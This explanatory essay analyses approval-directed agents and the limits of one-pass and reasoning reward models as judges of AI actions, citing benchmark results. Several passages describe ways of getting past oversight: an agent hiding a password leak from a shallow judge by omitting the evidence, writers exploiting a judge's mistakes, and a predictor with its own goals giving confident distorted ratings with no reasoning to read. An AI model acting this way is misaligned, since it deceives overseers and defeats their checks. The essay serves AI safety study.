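The approval predictor comes from Christiano's proposal *Approval directed agents*. The proposed AI system estimates how highly a human overseer would rate each possible action "if he considered it at length", then takes the action with the highest estimate. Because the overseer doesn't actually rate most of the actions, the imagined deliberation can last for hours and include assistants, powerful computers and the benefit of hindsight.

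An overseer who thinks for three hours may find a problem in the first hour, test a solution in the second and discover in the third that it makes things worse. Each step depends on the one before, so a one-pass predictor with a fixed number of layers can't replay them all and has to approximate the result. It can learn which features of an action usually lead to approval, much as the chess transformers learned which positions usually lead to a win. These judgments can be very accurate for familiar actions, but they are least reliable for unusual ones, where long deliberation would be most useful.

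The predictor is then uncertain about anything that only deliberation would reveal, and the rating scale determines how that uncertainty affects the choice of action. Christiano gives the example of a bridge with a 1% chance of collapsing. The AI system believes that the overseer knows whether the bridge is safe. If the overseer rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, the expected rating for crossing is 0.99, so the system crosses.

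Christiano's remedy is to rate disasters far lower than unnecessary caution. Suppose a safe crossing gets 1, a collapse gets −1,000 and an unnecessary detour gets 0.9. With a 1% chance of collapse, the expected rating for crossing is 0.99 − 10 = −9.01, so the system takes the detour. A shallow predictor needs such a scale more than a deep one because it leaves more questions unresolved.

Choosing the action with the highest rating can also turn rare mistakes into common ones. Suppose the predictor badly overrates one action in a thousand, and its mistakes are independent. A system that compares 10 actions has about a 1% chance of including an overrated one, but a system that compares 1,000 has about a 63% chance. If the overrated action gets the highest rating, the system takes it. The dangerous optimization happens in a loop outside the network, and the designer can let that loop run for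 any length of time. Limiting the network's depth doesn't limit the loop, and may make the problem worse by causing the predictor to make more mistakes.

Christiano also worried that optimization inside the predictor might pursue its own goals while working out what the overseer would say. *Approval directed agents* calls this probably the most important question for further work. It proposes making the internal decisions approval-directed as well, so that the system performs a calculation because the overseer would approve of it. For example, an overseer could rate a chess program's choices about which moves to explore, as well as the move it finally plays.

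Christiano acknowledges that the proposal can't extend to a computer's most basic operations, because they don't involve decisions that anyone could rate. Ordinary transformer training doesn't apply it at all, since it scores only the final prediction and not what happens between layers. The proposal would work better if the system wrote out its deliberation in steps and a judge rated each step.

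### What a one-pass judge can check

The argument of He and colleagues implies that such a judge could itself be a one-pass network only if each step followed easily from the question and a few earlier steps. Otherwise the judge would have to do the missing serial work.

In the extreme case, the chain contains only an answer, such as the product of a long list of A5 permutations. If a one-pass judge could reliably recognize the right product, we could find it by running the judge on all 60 possible products in parallel and taking the one it accepted. So if no shallow circuit can multiply long lists of these permutations, no such judge can exist.

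He and colleagues apply this reasoning to final answers in general, but it works only when there are few enough possible answers to try them all. When there are too many, an answer that contains its own evidence can be much easier to check than to find. For example, a maze may have trillions of possible routes, but a judge can check any complete route by confirming in parallel that each corridor exists.

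A proposed action often comes without that evidence. For example, an agent might propose a code change that sends a password through ten functions and into a public log. To find the problem from the code alone, a judge limited to one forward pass has to follow the password through all ten functions, or combine their effects in parallel, within its layers. If the agent describes what each function does with the password, the judge can check all ten descriptions at the same time. But an agent trying to get the change approved would have no reason to provide them.

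The depth limit therefore weakens the judge as well as any optimizer inside it. A shallow judge may be less able to plot against its overseer, but it is also easier to fool, because the agent may have written thousands of tokens of reasoning before it proposed the action.

One-pass judges can still be useful for simpler decisions. Jev, a model that TypeSafe AI introduced in September 2026, returns a probability for every possible answer in a single pass. Its intended uses include sorting requests and blocking unwanted content. According to He and colleagues, tasks like these should fit into one pass. That is plausible for openly forbidden requests, but less so when recognizing the harm takes several steps of reasoning.

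### Judges that reason before they score

Reward models are the closest thing to an approval predictor in current use. They score a language model's answers so that training can favor the better ones. Many newer reward models write out their reasoning before they give a score. Each token they write adds another forward pass, so the depth of one pass no longer limits their serial computation, which removes the assurance that limit provided.

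In *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much the reasoning helps by training a model with 8 billion weights to choose the better of two answers, either with its first token or after a chain of thought. The last column shows Skywork-Reward-V2, which scores answers without written reasoning. It builds on a Qwen3 model of the same size but was trained on about 20 million labeled examples, compared with 20,000 for Wu and colleagues' model.

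| Benchmark | First token | After reasoning | Skywork-Reward-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (chat, safety and reasoning) | 87.5% | 91.9% | 93.7% |
| RM-Bench (subtle errors and misleading style) | 80.3% | 88.2% | 82.6% |
| JudgeBench (correctness on hard problems) | 65.1% | 72.4% | 73.4% |
| Average | 77.6% | 84.2% | 83.2% |

Reasoning raised the average by 6.6 points, but a judgment took about 27 seconds instead of 0.12. The one-pass model with far more training data nearly matched the reasoning model's average and beat it on two of the three benchmarks. We would expect this if training can store many of the judgments that another model has to work out. The one-pass model did worse on RM-Bench, where the judge has to notice small errors and ignore style. The two models' training differed in more than the amount of data, so we can't tell from this comparison exactly how much reasoning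 a larger training set replaces.

On JudgeBench, reasoning corrected a wrong first-token answer in 25.7% of cases, but replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in another 18.1%. The benefit of longer reasoning varied across other studies. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) found that longer reasoning improved accuracy for models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights. *OSReward* (2026), which tested judges of AI agents that operate computers, found that it added a few points for the weakest judge and almost nothing for the best ones.

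A judge that does better on a fixed test may be worse for training other models. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained judges of creative writing, then used them to train models that write stories. The judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate at every size. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, a larger judge preferred the writers trained by judges that answered at once. When the judges and writers had 4 billion weights each, the best writer trained by the answer-only judge had a rating of 961, compared with 803 for the best writer trained by the reasoning judge. The rating of the writer trained by the reasoning judge later fell to 501.

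One possible explanation is that the writers learned to exploit the reasoning judges' mistakes. But the two kinds of judge were also trained differently, and the larger judge that rated the writers answered without reasoning, so its ratings may have favored judges that also didn't reason. A smaller follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive. Raychev and colleagues therefore show only that a judge's accuracy on a fixed set of answers doesn't guarantee good results once another model is optimizing against it, not that reasoning makes a judge worse for training.

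Wu and colleagues also combined the two ways of judging in a model that gives its first-token answer when it is confident and otherwise reasons in writing. It stopped after the first token in 39% of cases, and about 4% of those answers were wrong. Overall, it was as accurate as when it always reasoned, and it used 22.5% fewer tokens. But in an approval predictor, this arrangement would let the predictor's own confidence determine when it had to write anything. A predictor with its own goals could give a distorted rating with high confidence and leave no reasoning to read.
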